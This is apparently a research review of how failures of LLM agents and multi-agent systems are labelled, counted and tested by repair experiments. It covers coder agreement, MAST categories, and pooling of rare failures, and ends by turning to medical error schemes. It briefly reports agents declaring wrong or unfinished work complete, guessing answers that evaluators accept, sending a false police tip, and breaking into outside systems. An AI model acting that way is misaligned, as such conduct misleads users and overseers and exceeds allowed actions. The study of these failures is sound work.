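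Three models also disagreed when classifying the same failures in *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems. Each model received the system's final response, the correct answer and the same list of failure types. The models often agreed on whether a run had failed but differed considerably on how it had failed. In one case, a system replied that it couldn't answer because its tools couldn't determine a politician's country. One model labelled this an "empty prediction" and another a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, since the system did reply and its reply contained nothing false about the politician. More careful definitions would probably have prevented this disagreement, but that is less clear for disagreements about strategy.

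The models also lacked information. Sometimes a system kept producing the right answer in a loop but never finished, and a model that read only the text could mistake this for success. Fei and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two automated coders with their experts. A model that read the transcript in a single pass reached a kappa of 0.53 for failure patterns, while an agent that could also open the code, data and logs reached 0.75. The agent also had much more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole improvement.

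### One model for every study

If different models disagree, researchers could all use the same one. Two teams using the same model, prompt and codebook would at least share the same coding tendencies, so their counts would be easier to compare. MP-Bench gives some support for this, since repeated runs of one model disagreed with each other much less than different models did.

A consistent coder can still be consistently wrong. In the same experiments, the most self-consistent coder was not the most accurate one, at least if the human labels are the standard. Mixed groups of models came closer to the human annotators than single models did. To compare them, In and colleagues scored how well each group ranked the steps that most annotators had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the longer logs, single models run three times scored between 0.37 and 0.44, while groups of three different models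 scored between 0.48 and 0.50.

The choice of model would also affect how many failures are counted. For MASIF, four models labelled the same 90 traces. At least three agreed on 174 errors, but all four agreed on only 81. Claude and GLM tended to record smaller and repeated errors, while Gemini and DeepSeek were more selective. If the whole field used Claude as its coder, agents would appear to make more mistakes than if it used Gemini, and nobody would see the difference without a second coder.

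When a model codes failures, its bias will probably vary with the system, which can distort comparisons between agents. For example, a model that reads only transcripts will miss errors hidden in files, so it will undercount the failures of an agent that does most of its work in files. A constant bias might not matter for comparisons, because a model that always overcounts failures by a fifth can still show which of two agents fails more often. A single model is still useful as a common coder if each team also has people label a sample from its own system without seeing the model's answers.

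### Which figures can be compared

| Study | What was labelled | Who coded | Independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues, MP-Bench | Every incorrect step in 289 logs | Three hired specialists | Yes | All three marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | One agent and one decisive step per failed run | Three annotators | Yes in the first round, but overlap unclear | Alpha 0.72 for agent, 0.64 for step |
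| Fei and colleagues, AutoResearchEval | 45 failure patterns in 50 runs | Three experts | Only between rounds of revision | Kappa 0.85 |
| Lu and colleagues, proposed labels | Fault paths, query purposes and failure modes | Two reviewers per label | Separate decisions, but proposed label visible | 97–98%, kappa 0.53 to 0.73 |
| Lu and colleagues, recoding | Failure modes in 154 runs | Two authors of the codebook | Yes | 93.5% identical |
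| Huang and colleagues, MASIF | Local errors in 45 traces | Two auditors | Separate decisions, with a model's labels visible | Both kept 88% of proposed errors; both found 5 of 21 missed ones |
| Zhou and colleagues, AlphaDiana | 17 error types in 42 runs | Two people | Yes | 86.8%, kappa 0.47 |
| Zhou and colleagues, AlphaDiana | The same | One model against each person | Yes | 88.0%, kappa 0.54 |
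| Huang and colleagues, BenchTrace | Failure modes in six settings | Two models | Separate, but from the same draft | Kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Ma and colleagues, MAESTRO | Type of failure in finished runs | Three models | Yes | Models diverge; no coefficient |

Agreement scores are safest to compare within a study that kept the cases and categories fixed. The two AlphaDiana rows meet this condition, as do the 0.53 and 0.75 for the two automated coders of research agents. The BenchTrace kappas don't meet it because each setting had its own failure modes, so the 0.64 for shopping doesn't mean the models were better at classifying shopping failures.

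Most of the figures in the last column can't be compared across studies. Much of the gap between the 16.2% from MP-Bench and the 97.4% for fault paths comes from how they were calculated. The first figure excludes steps that no annotator marked, while the second includes paths that both reviewers accepted. If each MP-Bench annotator had marked a tenth of all steps, the same pattern of marks would have produced about 90% raw agreement between any two of them.

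The studies can be roughly compared on agreement on "yes" alone, which is how often a second person records an error that the first one recorded. For people who looked for errors without a suggested label, it was about 48% in MP-Bench and 55% in AlphaDiana. For the errors that Gemini had missed in MASIF, it was 38%. The order of the three figures means little, because the studies differ in what counts as an error and how long the traces are. But judging from all three, a second person who searches the same trace will probably miss or reject roughly half of what the first one recorded. An error count from a single reader therefore depends heavily on who that reader is, even when the codebook stays the same.

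## Experiments that test a label by repairing the failure

Even coders who always agree could be using a category that has nothing to do with why runs fail. Researchers can check this by repairing the failure. If a label names a real cause, a repair aimed at that cause should work more often than running the agent again.

Repairs need to be compared with plain retries because language models behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent fails to book a train, but succeeds in 30 of 100 fresh attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in 35 of 100 attempts after a developer corrects the step they blamed, the correction accounts for only about five of those successes. Even a large improvement may not mean the diagnosis was right, because sensible advice may help an agent whatever went wrong. In a stricter test, researchers therefore also give some agents advice meant for a different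 failure.

### Replacing the step that annotators blamed

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, collected 102 failed runs by coding agents. Two annotators independently marked the decisive step in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. They agreed at a kappa of 0.78 and then resolved their disagreements. To test the labels, the annotators corrected the blamed step in 30 randomly chosen runs without looking at the reference solution. They kept everything before that step unchanged and let the agent continue from the corrected step. All 30 runs then succeeded.

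This is good evidence that the annotators found places where a correction would save the run. Wang and colleagues add that the result proves only that the blamed step lies "on a causal path" to the failure, not that it was the sole cause.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because a step counts as decisive if any correction there would have worked. Suppose an agent misreads a bug report at step 3 and writes a faulty edit at step 20. A person who understands the bug could save the run by correcting the plan at step 3 or by supplying the right code at step 20, so an annotator who blamed either step would pass. To show that step 20 was the earliest decisive step, the annotators would have had to try corrections at earlier steps and find that none worked. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many of the 30 runs would have succeeded if retried without a correction.

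Their selection of runs probably helped too. They started with 500 candidates and removed those with unclear descriptions or tests that checked unstated requirements, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might reflect several mistakes. The 30 successes therefore come from the failures most likely to have a single cause. These successes support the annotators' choice of step but provide little evidence about any category a coder might assign to it.

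*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar test and repaired far fewer runs. A language model identifies a step as the cause of the failure, rewrites the plan or instruction at that point and reruns the agents from there. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web tasks and 28% on another. The researchers count a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents followed the new instruction faithfully and still failed. By that standard, they could confirm or refute only 30–60% of the diagnoses.

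A failed repair is hard to interpret because the remedy may be too weak even if the diagnosis is right. If a browsing agent fails because it has no way to search within a page, a clearer instruction won't help.

### Guided repair against running the task again

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared guided repair with plain retries on a much larger sample. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They condensed MAST into four categories, which they call symptoms because a category may describe a consequence of the original mistake. Three annotators independently coded every failure.

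| Category | MAST modes it draws on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment; extended to cover execution and context failures | 0.72 |
| Plan–action–outcome inconsistency | Reasoning–action mismatch | 0.69 |

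Annotators could assign several categories to a failure and marked one as primary. Kappa was 0.62 for the primary category and 0.57 for the exact set of categories. Agreement was surprisingly low for repetition, which the codebook counts only if the agent carried on after it was clear from the trace that its plan couldn't work. Annotators can easily disagree about when that became clear. A fourth annotator reviewed every case and wrote the final annotation, which didn't fully match any of the original three in 100 cases.

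The published agreement figures and category shares can't all describe the same set of labels, so the kappa of 0.62 needs checking before anyone relies on it. Pairs of annotators chose the same primary category in 90% of cases. With that much agreement, kappa would be as low as 0.62 only if they had put about 85% of their primary labels in one category. Yet the largest category has only 38% of the final primary labels, and the final annotation fully matched at least one annotator's in 436 cases.

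The repair experiment used a set of rules and a language model, rather than the human labels, to check each step of a run for the four symptoms. At the first step with strong enough evidence, the researchers' software stopped the run, restored it to that point and added an instruction that listed the symptoms and the evidence for them. The agents then continued. The table compares this method with five alternatives.

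| Method | Information added | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided repair at the flagged step | Symptoms and evidence | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun | None | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | Previous answer, request to reflect | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with a critic | Previous answer, generic criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Repair at a random step | Generic request to recheck | 1 | 3.73% |
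| Repair at the last step | Generic request to recheck | 1 | 1.31% |

Guided repair, with one attempt, worked nearly three times as often as a full rerun with up to three. It also did best on each of the three systems. This suggests that something in the diagnosis was useful, but the experiment can't show that it was the category. Guided repair differs from repair at a random step in both its location and its instruction, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. The instruction also combines a category with evidence. An agent might benefit from being told that a page returned an error, even without the label "unresolved runtime condition".

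The comparison with full reruns may also be unfair. The logs show 1,021 API calls for full reruns across the three systems. If every unsuccessful case used its three attempts, that is fewer than one call per attempt, although a complete run by several agents should need more. Guided repair averaged about 2.5 logged calls per attempt. Either many reruns crashed early or some of their calls were not logged. Luan and colleagues count crashes as failed repairs, so crashes would make full reruns look worse than they are.

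Both methods' success rates may include answers that were right by luck. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the agents couldn't extract the weather data. In a full rerun they still couldn't extract it, but they answered 30% from general historical patterns, and the automatic evaluator accepted this. Luan and colleagues rightly say that the rerun hadn't repaired anything. The same evaluator judged the guided repairs, so some of those successes may also have been luck.

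Successful runs were unstable too. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each, and 39 failed at least once. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the agents have overcome a problem, and one failed run doesn't necessarily mean they can't do the task.

### Giving the agent advice for a different failure

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, included the control that Luan and colleagues lacked. They studied small language models that write programs for a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. When a program fails, a set of rules assigns one of 14 failure labels. The label selects a short piece of fixed advice, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model then writes a new program, and the robot starts again from the original scene.

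The main experiment used 252 failures and allowed up to five retries for each.

| Advice given before each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task, where available | 86.1% |
| The same fixed advice for every failure on a task | 86.1% |

Aphale and Singh found that matched advice beat plain retries by 17 percentage points, but advice for a different failure worked just as well. Without that second comparison, they might have credited the labels for the gain. The advice seems to have helped because it contained useful reminders about the task, which the model could have used before it failed. In a separate experiment, giving the fixed advice from the start, with a changed instruction for writing the program, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%.

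The result doesn't rule out a small benefit from the right label. The 95% confidence interval runs from matched advice being 6.3 points worse than mismatched advice to its being 4.8 points better. The tasks were also simple and the labels coarse, and a web agent with a broken tool may need much more specific help than a robot that has to lift a cube.

On another task, matched advice reduced recovery from 97.5% without it to 82.5% with it. The robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the advice for a failed grasp was to hold the object at its centre. "Failed grasp" may have been an accurate label for these failures, but its standard remedy didn't suit the task. A repair test that uses one remedy per category can therefore reject a good category.

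### What the ChatDev repairs tested

The Berkeley team that built MAST also used it to choose repairs. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. MAST classes this as disobeying a role specification. The team rewrote the role prompts so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases. In a second version, they changed the workflow so that the agents kept revising a program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed they had addressed every review comment.

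*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new prompts and to 40.6% with the new workflow. The gains of 9.4% and 15.6% in the paper's main text are therefore percentage points. They amount to three and five extra tasks, which could easily be chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new workflow.

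The team's evidence from AG2 is stronger because they repeated each experiment six times on 200 mathematics problems. A prompt with a verification section raised accuracy by about five points with both models tested. Splitting the work among three specialised agents raised accuracy by a similar amount with one model but made no significant difference with the other.

These experiments test the fixes more than the categories. A developer who had never heard of MAST might also have tried clearer roles and another round of review, and the team didn't compare its fixes with ones chosen without MAST. If "disobey role specification" names a distinct cause, a repair aimed at it should mainly reduce that failure. The team's automated annotator instead recorded fewer failures across the modes, as one would expect from any general improvement. The new workflow also changed when agents stop and how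 they check their work, so its success can't distinguish MAST's termination mode from its verification modes.

### A new taxonomy for each system

Cemri and colleagues judge a taxonomy by whether it helps improve an agent, which fits their view that no hidden true taxonomy exists. Their method, AdaMAST, creates a new taxonomy for each system. A language model reads the system's traces, identifies the agents' roles and proposes failure modes in three groups, each with its own kind of remedy: changing the software around the agents, changing an agent's role, or supplying knowledge about the task. The method then merges duplicates, discards modes without evidence in the traces and has four models check that they can apply the result consistently. Among the taxonomies for six domains, any two shared on average only 14% of their combined modes.

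The researchers tested the taxonomies by using them to guide an automated search for better agent designs, giving them to coding agents as a checklist to use during a run, and using them to pick the best of five finished runs. The "general feedback" column covers free-text criticism in the first two tests and a general-purpose verifier in the third.

| Test | Starting point | General feedback | MAST | Tailored taxonomy |
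|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a system for 655 olympiad problems | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| SWE-agent fixing 50 software bugs | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Code fixing 50 bugs, three times | 64.0% | Not tested | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Picking runs by the agent Terminus 2 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Picking runs by Claude Code | 57.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Picking runs by ForgeCode | 81.8% | 86.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% |

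The tailored taxonomy came first every time, but its lead over MAST is often small. For SWE-agent, it is one more bug out of 50. The lead of about 16 olympiad problems is harder to dismiss, but each figure comes from a single search, and another search could have given a different result.

Cemri and colleagues also tried taxonomies made for the wrong domain, which did about as well as the matching ones at picking runs. For Terminus 2, a command-line agent, a taxonomy made for olympiad mathematics scored 74.2%, and the agent's own scored 73.0%. The researchers explain that their selection method can work without the unhelpful failure modes by relying on general signs of trouble, such as error messages. In a search for better designs on 40 science questions, the matching taxonomy averaged 37.8% and two mismatched ones averaged 35.6% and 33.3%. The matching taxonomy did best, as expected, but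 only by one or two questions.

Named categories didn't clearly beat ordinary prose either. The researchers gave the search the same diagnoses as named failure modes or as a prose summary, and later accuracy on a set of mathematics problems averaged 56.7% with the names and 61.1% with the prose. They consider the difference noise and argue that a taxonomy is valuable because it can be reused. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a list of known failures, but it gives little reason to think the list has to divide them in one particular way.

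The comparison with human experts gives more support to the categories themselves. Experts had already labelled 117 traces using 20 handmade categories. When the researchers reduced both schemes to three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures), a panel of language models matched the experts' labels better with AdaMAST's categories (kappa 0.68) than with the experts' own (0.52). On the 20 original categories, however, the panel's kappa was only about 0.34.

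A taxonomy can make a diagnosis worse. In another experiment, models predicted whether a run had succeeded. Their predictions on mathematics problems became less accurate when they first had to check the run against every failure mode. The models found real flaws in successful runs and wrongly concluded that those runs had failed.

### How two taxonomies can both pass

A repair can show that changing a step changes the outcome. With the right controls, it can also show that a category helps people choose what to change. It can't show that the category is the only correct description, because many failures have more than one remedy. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task.

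The trip to the closed museum is an example. A coder who records the invention of information would tell the search agent to report when it can't find the opening hours. A coder who records incorrect verification would have the checking agent call the museum. Either repair would prevent the wasted trip, so both taxonomies would pass the test. Aphale and Singh's experiment suggests that two taxonomies could also both pass simply because any reasonable advice would have helped.

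A better way to compare taxonomies is to test a distinction that one makes and the other doesn't. Dong and colleagues split MAST's step repetition into cases where the agent has no other plan and cases where it doesn't notice that its clicks have no effect. Researchers could take failures of both kinds and randomly either suggest a new plan to the agent or point out that the screen hasn't changed. The split is useful for repair if each remedy works mainly on the kind of failure it addresses. If both work equally well on both kinds, a developer choosing between these remedies loses nothing by merging the two categories.

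A repair experiment needs an agreed measure of success, which is a particular problem for safety. Completing the task isn't enough to make a run successful, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows. Someone has to decide which harms make a run a failure before a repair experiment can test the categories for those harms.

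## What later studies can add to earlier ones

A repair experiment tests a category on one system and one set of tasks. To learn more, researchers have to build on each other's results. They can pool their counts, replicate a finding on new runs, or follow a failure mode over several years to see whether newer agents avoid it. They can also apply a lesson from one system to another, such as the lesson that agents tend to accept their own work without checking it.

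Lessons are the easiest findings to pass on, because a developer only has to recognise the problem in a new system. Pooled counts and trends are much harder, because studies must use the same categories and count failures in the same way.

### One hundred failed runs, two rankings

Suppose a team has 100 failed runs. In 60 of them, the agent makes a bad tool call and then misses a check that would have caught it. In the other 40, it only misses a check.

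| Counting rule | Tool errors | Missed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts | 60 of 160 labels (37.5%) | 100 of 160 labels (62.5%) |
| Only the first error in each run counts | 60 of 100 runs (60%) | 40 of 100 runs (40%) |

A team that counts every label would start by working on checks, while a team that counts only the first error in each run would start with tool calls. Their priorities would differ despite having the same runs and categories, even if the coders agreed perfectly.

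If these were two studies from different years, a reader might conclude that tool errors had risen from 37.5% to 60%. Averaging the two gives 48.75%, which doesn't measure anything useful. The reader also can't convert one result into the other without knowing how many runs had both errors and which error came first, and a table of percentages includes neither. If none of the 60 runs with a bad tool call had also contained a missed check, the 60/40 split would be the same, but counting every label would give 60/40 too.

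The rankings also aren't enough to decide what to repair. Better checks could save up to 100 runs and better tool calls at most 60, but an agent that notices a problem still has to solve it. The 40 runs coded only as a missed check must also contain a mistake that the scheme has no category for, because a missed check can't spoil a run unless there was something to catch. Similarly, when one agent approves another's wrong calculation, a MAST coder can record the missed check but has no category for the wrong calculation.

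### Adding a primary label

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) used MAST with a different counting rule. The paper presents a controller that decides when a cheap language model working on a task should consult a more expensive one. The more expensive model also labelled over 1,600 failed runs with every MAST mode that occurred, and chose one primary mode for each run. Human annotators chose the same primary mode as the model in 35 of 40 sampled runs.

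The primary labels are comparable within the study because the tasks, the coder and the counting rule stayed the same. The table shows software repair results under four ways of deciding when to consult the advisor.

| When the agent consults the advisor | Tasks solved | Failures mainly of verification | Failures mainly from ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system's own coordinating model chooses to | 29.3% | 83% | 0% |
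| At random points | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| At points set by fixed rules | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| When the trained controller chooses to | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that well-timed advice reduces verification failures and exposes a new bottleneck, the working model's failure to act on the advice. This is plausible, but some of the change may come from the labels. A model that wrongly declares a task finished has failed at verification. If an advisor has just told it that the work is off track, it has also ignored another agent's input. Only one of these can be the primary label, so a run can move from one category to the other even though the model has made the same mistake.

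The counts fit this explanation. Compared with random advice, the trained controller left about 44 fewer failures that were mainly verification problems, but about 28 more from ignored input. When Sowietzki and colleagues counted every failure mode in each run, verification failures remained common under all the arrangements. The improvement in tasks solved is real, but the primary labels probably make the change in the types of remaining failures look larger than it was.

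They also report that ignored input was much more common in their experiments than in MAST's data, at 17.3% compared with 1.9%. MAST's figure is a share of all labels, whereas theirs appears to be the share of failed runs with ignored input as the primary label. Their system also includes an agent whose only job is to give advice, which creates many more chances for input to be ignored. Ignored input is surely more common in their experiments, but the two percentages don't show that it is nine times as common.

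Adding a primary label was a good decision because the team also kept the other labels. Someone with the full set of labels could count them by MAST's rule. If the coder had recorded only the primary mode, that count would require rereading 1,600 runs.

### Changing the groups

In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) kept MAST's failure modes but grouped them differently. They studied systems that learn from training examples which roles their agents should have and which agents should exchange messages, then gave these systems tasks from other fields. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation.

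A language model assigned each of 100 logs to one or more MAST modes. The researchers put six of these modes, including role violations and step repetition, into a new group of failures related to team structure. This group made up 59.1% of errors. None of MAST's three groups matches it, but this does little harm because anyone with the counts for the individual modes can regroup them.

The interpretation by So and colleagues is more doubtful. They take the 59.1% as a sign that the systems fail mainly because their roles and connections don't suit the new tasks. But agents that work alone also repeat steps, even though they have no team structure.

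### Fourteen matching percentages

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that diagnoses faults in cloud software. Its appendix gives the prevalence of each MAST mode "across our trajectories", meaning the study's own runs. System design issues come to 44.2%, the same figure as in the October 2025 version of MAST. The figures for the other two groups and all 14 modes also match that version, apart from rounding.

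Jha and colleagues almost certainly reprinted these figures rather than measuring them. Their agent, tasks and models differed from the Berkeley team's, so 14 matching percentages can't reasonably be a coincidence. Their agent also works alone, so it can't ignore other agents or withhold information from them, yet the list includes rates for both. The reprinting was probably a writing mistake, since their appendix gives separate counts for three models that seem to be their own.

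The slip matters because the paper's argument relies on the figures. Jha and colleagues write that their new design eliminates the system design and verification failures "that account for over two-thirds of observed failures", but the Berkeley team observed those failures in seven other systems. A reader who pooled the two papers would also count the same 1,642 traces twice and wrongly believe that a second team had found exactly the same percentages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reprint the same shares in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, but they avoid this problem by naming MAST as the source and stating that a language model labelled the traces.

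The team's own counts are a more useful addition. Step repetition and reasoning–action mismatch were the most common failure modes, as they are in MAST. This partly replicates MAST's finding on new runs. It also casts doubt on the group name "inter-agent misalignment", under which MAST lists reasoning–action mismatch, because the mismatch is evidently common with only one agent.

Jha and colleagues also coded successful runs, which shows whether a mode is more common in failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With two other models, the rates were 83% against 43% and 94% against 50%. Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, appeared in more than half of both failed and successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, so it may be a poor guide to what makes this kind of agent fail.

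The verification result needs caution because it is partly true by definition. The coder has to record incorrect verification when an agent accepts its own wrong diagnosis after checking it, but may not when an agent checks a correct diagnosis just as carelessly.

### The same names for different measurements

All these studies use MAST's names for failure modes, but their percentages measure different things.

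| Study | Runs coded | Labels per run | What a percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, October 2025 | 1,642 traces from seven systems | Several | All labels |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Over 1,600 failed runs | Several, one of them primary | Failed runs, by primary label |
| So and colleagues | 100 logs from systems facing unfamiliar tasks | One or more | All errors recorded |
| Jha and colleagues, own counts | Successful and failed runs of a single agent | Several | Failed runs, or successful runs, that show the mode |

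To compare rates, researchers would need to use the same version of MAST, select runs the same way, apply the same counting rule and calibrate their coders against each other. These steps would rule out differences in counting as the reason the rates differ, though differences between the systems and tasks could still explain it.

Reuse can also lose the qualifications attached to a result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the study with a case that didn't fit MAST cleanly, combines the larger data set from MAST's later version with the earlier version's figure of 79% for the total share of the first two groups. The later version gives 76.5%, a difference too small to matter much.

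The paper's opening claim, that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%, is more misleading. The Berkeley team measured these rates on benchmarks, using the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the rates don't show how often companies' deployed agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* warns that the rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks.

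A later paper can also report an earlier study's conjecture as a finding. The Berkeley team wrote "we conjecture" that better base models would not be enough to prevent all the failures in MAST. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the rest of that sentence as something the study "finds", and uses it to justify working on redundancy instead of better individual agents. MAST's counts couldn't have established the claim, because the team had set aside failures that simply reflected the limits of the model. Rerunning the same systems with stronger models would test it directly.

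### Sixty categories in six clusters

A different way to accumulate knowledge is to combine the taxonomies themselves. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais at Oxford attempt this in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, published in July 2026. They reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and listed every failure category the papers named, which gave them more than sixty. They then merged and split groups of categories until they had six clusters:

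- errors in calling tools
- failures of planning and of satisfying constraints
- decline over long tasks
- failures of coordination between agents
- safety and security failures
- problems with the validity of benchmarks

The synthesis defends its clusters by noting that several source papers drew similar distinctions although different teams had annotated the data. It considers this better evidence than one team's internal consistency. Teams that reached the same categories without reading each other's work would indeed provide stronger evidence than a high kappa among colleagues who wrote a codebook together, but the synthesis gives little evidence that this happened.

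The main problem is that the six clusters closely match the topics the researchers searched for, which were tool use, web and computer use, planning, multi-agent coordination and long tasks, and safety and security. They also included papers that examined the validity of benchmarks. Papers about tool use naturally report errors in tool use, so most of these clusters would have appeared whatever the papers had found. Only six of the 27 papers proposed or validated a failure taxonomy, so there were few taxonomies that could have converged.

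The Oxford researchers grouped the categories themselves and do not report testing whether others would group them the same way. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries somewhat differently. Some of their decisions are open to question. For example, they merged invented function names with incorrect numbers of function calls, because both concern which tool the agent identifies. But an agent that calls the right function twice has made a different mistake from one that calls a function that doesn't exist.

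Their leading example of convergence also fails. They write that MAST's three groups map closely onto two of their clusters, coordination between agents and the validity of benchmarks. The second match presumably refers to MAST's verification group, since both involve checking. But MAST's group covers agents that don't check their own work properly, while the Oxford cluster covers benchmarks whose tests are too weak or whose answers have leaked. Better tests would correct a benchmark's scores but wouldn't make agents check their work more carefully. Elsewhere, the synthesis covers all three MAST groups under coordination, which makes more sense but puts all of MAST in one cluster.

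Broad clusters can cover almost any failure. The five types in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* look nothing like the Oxford clusters, but they too are supposed to cover every MAST mode, so covering those modes is no reason to prefer either scheme.

The source teams weren't entirely independent either. Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica co-wrote both MAST and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use also used in the synthesis. The results are still useful, but the overlap makes it harder to treat the papers as independent evidence. Even teams with no authors in common read the same literature and often test the same few models.

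The best case for convergence is in tool use. ToolScan, a benchmark of tool-use errors, has seven categories, and a separate framework for testing web interfaces has four. Both cover wrong tools, bad arguments and pointless repetition, but only the four-category framework includes misread tool outputs. They probably overlap because a tool call has a fixed structure, with a function name and arguments that software can check. This agreement is a weak reason to expect the same for planning or coordination, where software can't tell the parts apart.

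In a fairer test, several people who had not seen the clusters would sort the sixty definitions, with the names of the source papers removed and the option to leave some definitions unsorted. If they formed similar groups, the clusters would have some support beyond the judgement of the three researchers who made them.

### What has accumulated

Public traces have been the most durable contribution. The Berkeley team released its traces along with the human labels, and the AgentRx team later ran its own diagnosis on over a thousand of them. If traces record enough, later researchers can use them to answer questions that the first readers didn't ask. They can also recount failures under a new rule, which they can't do from a published percentage alone.

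Some qualitative findings also recur. Agents often accept unfinished or wrong work, both in MAST and in Jha and colleagues' diagnosis runs. On software repair, this was the main failure in 86% of the failed runs that Sowietzki and colleagues coded without an advisor. In MAESTRO, Ma and colleagues similarly found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Agents also repeat actions that have already failed. The Oxford synthesis describes this in long software tasks, based on logs of tool calls. These logs are especially valuable evidence because they don't depend on MAST's codebook, which prompts every coder to look for repetition.

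A developer can respond to these findings by adding an independent check or stopping an agent that sends the same request five times, but the findings don't show how much either measure would help in a particular system. Ma and colleagues found that different language models failed in distinct ways, and Sowietzki and colleagues found that the pattern of failure changed with the task. Agents ignored advice 36–40% of the time at the final stage of software repair, but the rate stayed below 7% throughout a customer-service test.

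Researchers still lack comparable rates and trends for failure modes. They can track success on a benchmark because its scoring rule stays fixed. On TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that satisfy many constraints, the synthesis reports a rise from 0.6% with GPT-4 to about 65% for a later system with external checking software. These success rates can still mislead if the tests are poor. In one reanalysis of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after researchers corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests. No similar series exists for failure modes, so nobody can tell from the published shares whether agents in 2026 check their work better than those the Berkeley team studied.

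The share of failures due to a particular cause is a poor measure of progress. Suppose an old agent fails on 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because of missed checks, and a new one fails on 20, 10 of them because of missed checks. The share due to missed checks has risen from 33% to 50%, although the new agent fails because of them half as often. To measure the trend, researchers should report failures per attempt and have the same coders label old and new runs without knowing which are which.

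### Failures that no team sees twice

Incompatible categories are mostly a nuisance for common failures such as missed checks, because a team with a few hundred runs will see plenty of them and can study them without anyone else's data. Incompatible categories are a bigger problem for rare failures, which one team may not see often enough to study alone. Some of the most serious failures are rare, such as an agent breaking into an outside system.

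Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, and 30 teams each examine 1,000 runs. Each team has about a 10% chance of seeing it and about a 0.5% chance of seeing it twice. Together, the teams should expect to see three cases. But if one team recorded the failure as "tool misuse", another as "disobeyed task specification" and a third as "boundary violation", nobody would notice that all three had seen the same kind of failure.

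The usual ways of building a taxonomy make this worse. The Birmingham team, for example, added a failure type only when several episodes showed the same mechanism. That rule is sensible for a single data set, but a failure that each team sees at most once would never get its own category. Single-label schemes can also lose it if the coder decides that a more ordinary mistake was the main reason the run failed. Coders also overlook errors. If each reader catches about half of them, as the studies of agreement suggest, the three expected cases become one or two.

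Pooling matters just as much when nobody has seen a failure. If one team finds no cases in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 30 teams find none in a combined 30,000 comparable runs, the upper limit falls to about one in 10,000. But this calculation only works if every team would have recorded the failure had it occurred. Sowietzki and colleagues labelled only failed runs, which was reasonable for their purpose but means they would have missed an incident like the false police tip. Their 1,600 runs therefore can't count as evidence that such incidents are rare.

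## Medical error classifications and their reliability

Hospitals have the same difficulty with rare failures. A particular drug mix-up may happen on a ward only once in ten years, so staff have to learn about it from other wards' cases, which they can find only if everyone filed them under similar names. Hospitals usually file these cases as patient safety incidents, which are events in health care that harmed a patient or could have done so. Researchers have classified such incidents for decades and have tested several schemes on coders who didn't write them.

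### How medicine came to have so many schemes

Some of the basic ideas in medical error classification came from industry. Jens Rasmussen, who studied human error in industrial installations, divided errors by whether a person was exercising a practised skill, following a rule or reasoning about something new. The psychologist James Reason built on this division in 1990. *Exploring medical error taxonomies and human factors in simulation-based healthcare education* (Skrisovska, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) explains that such generic schemes apply almost anywhere but may be too broad to support recommendations in a particular field. Specialists in primary care, surgery and intensive care therefore wrote their own classifications.

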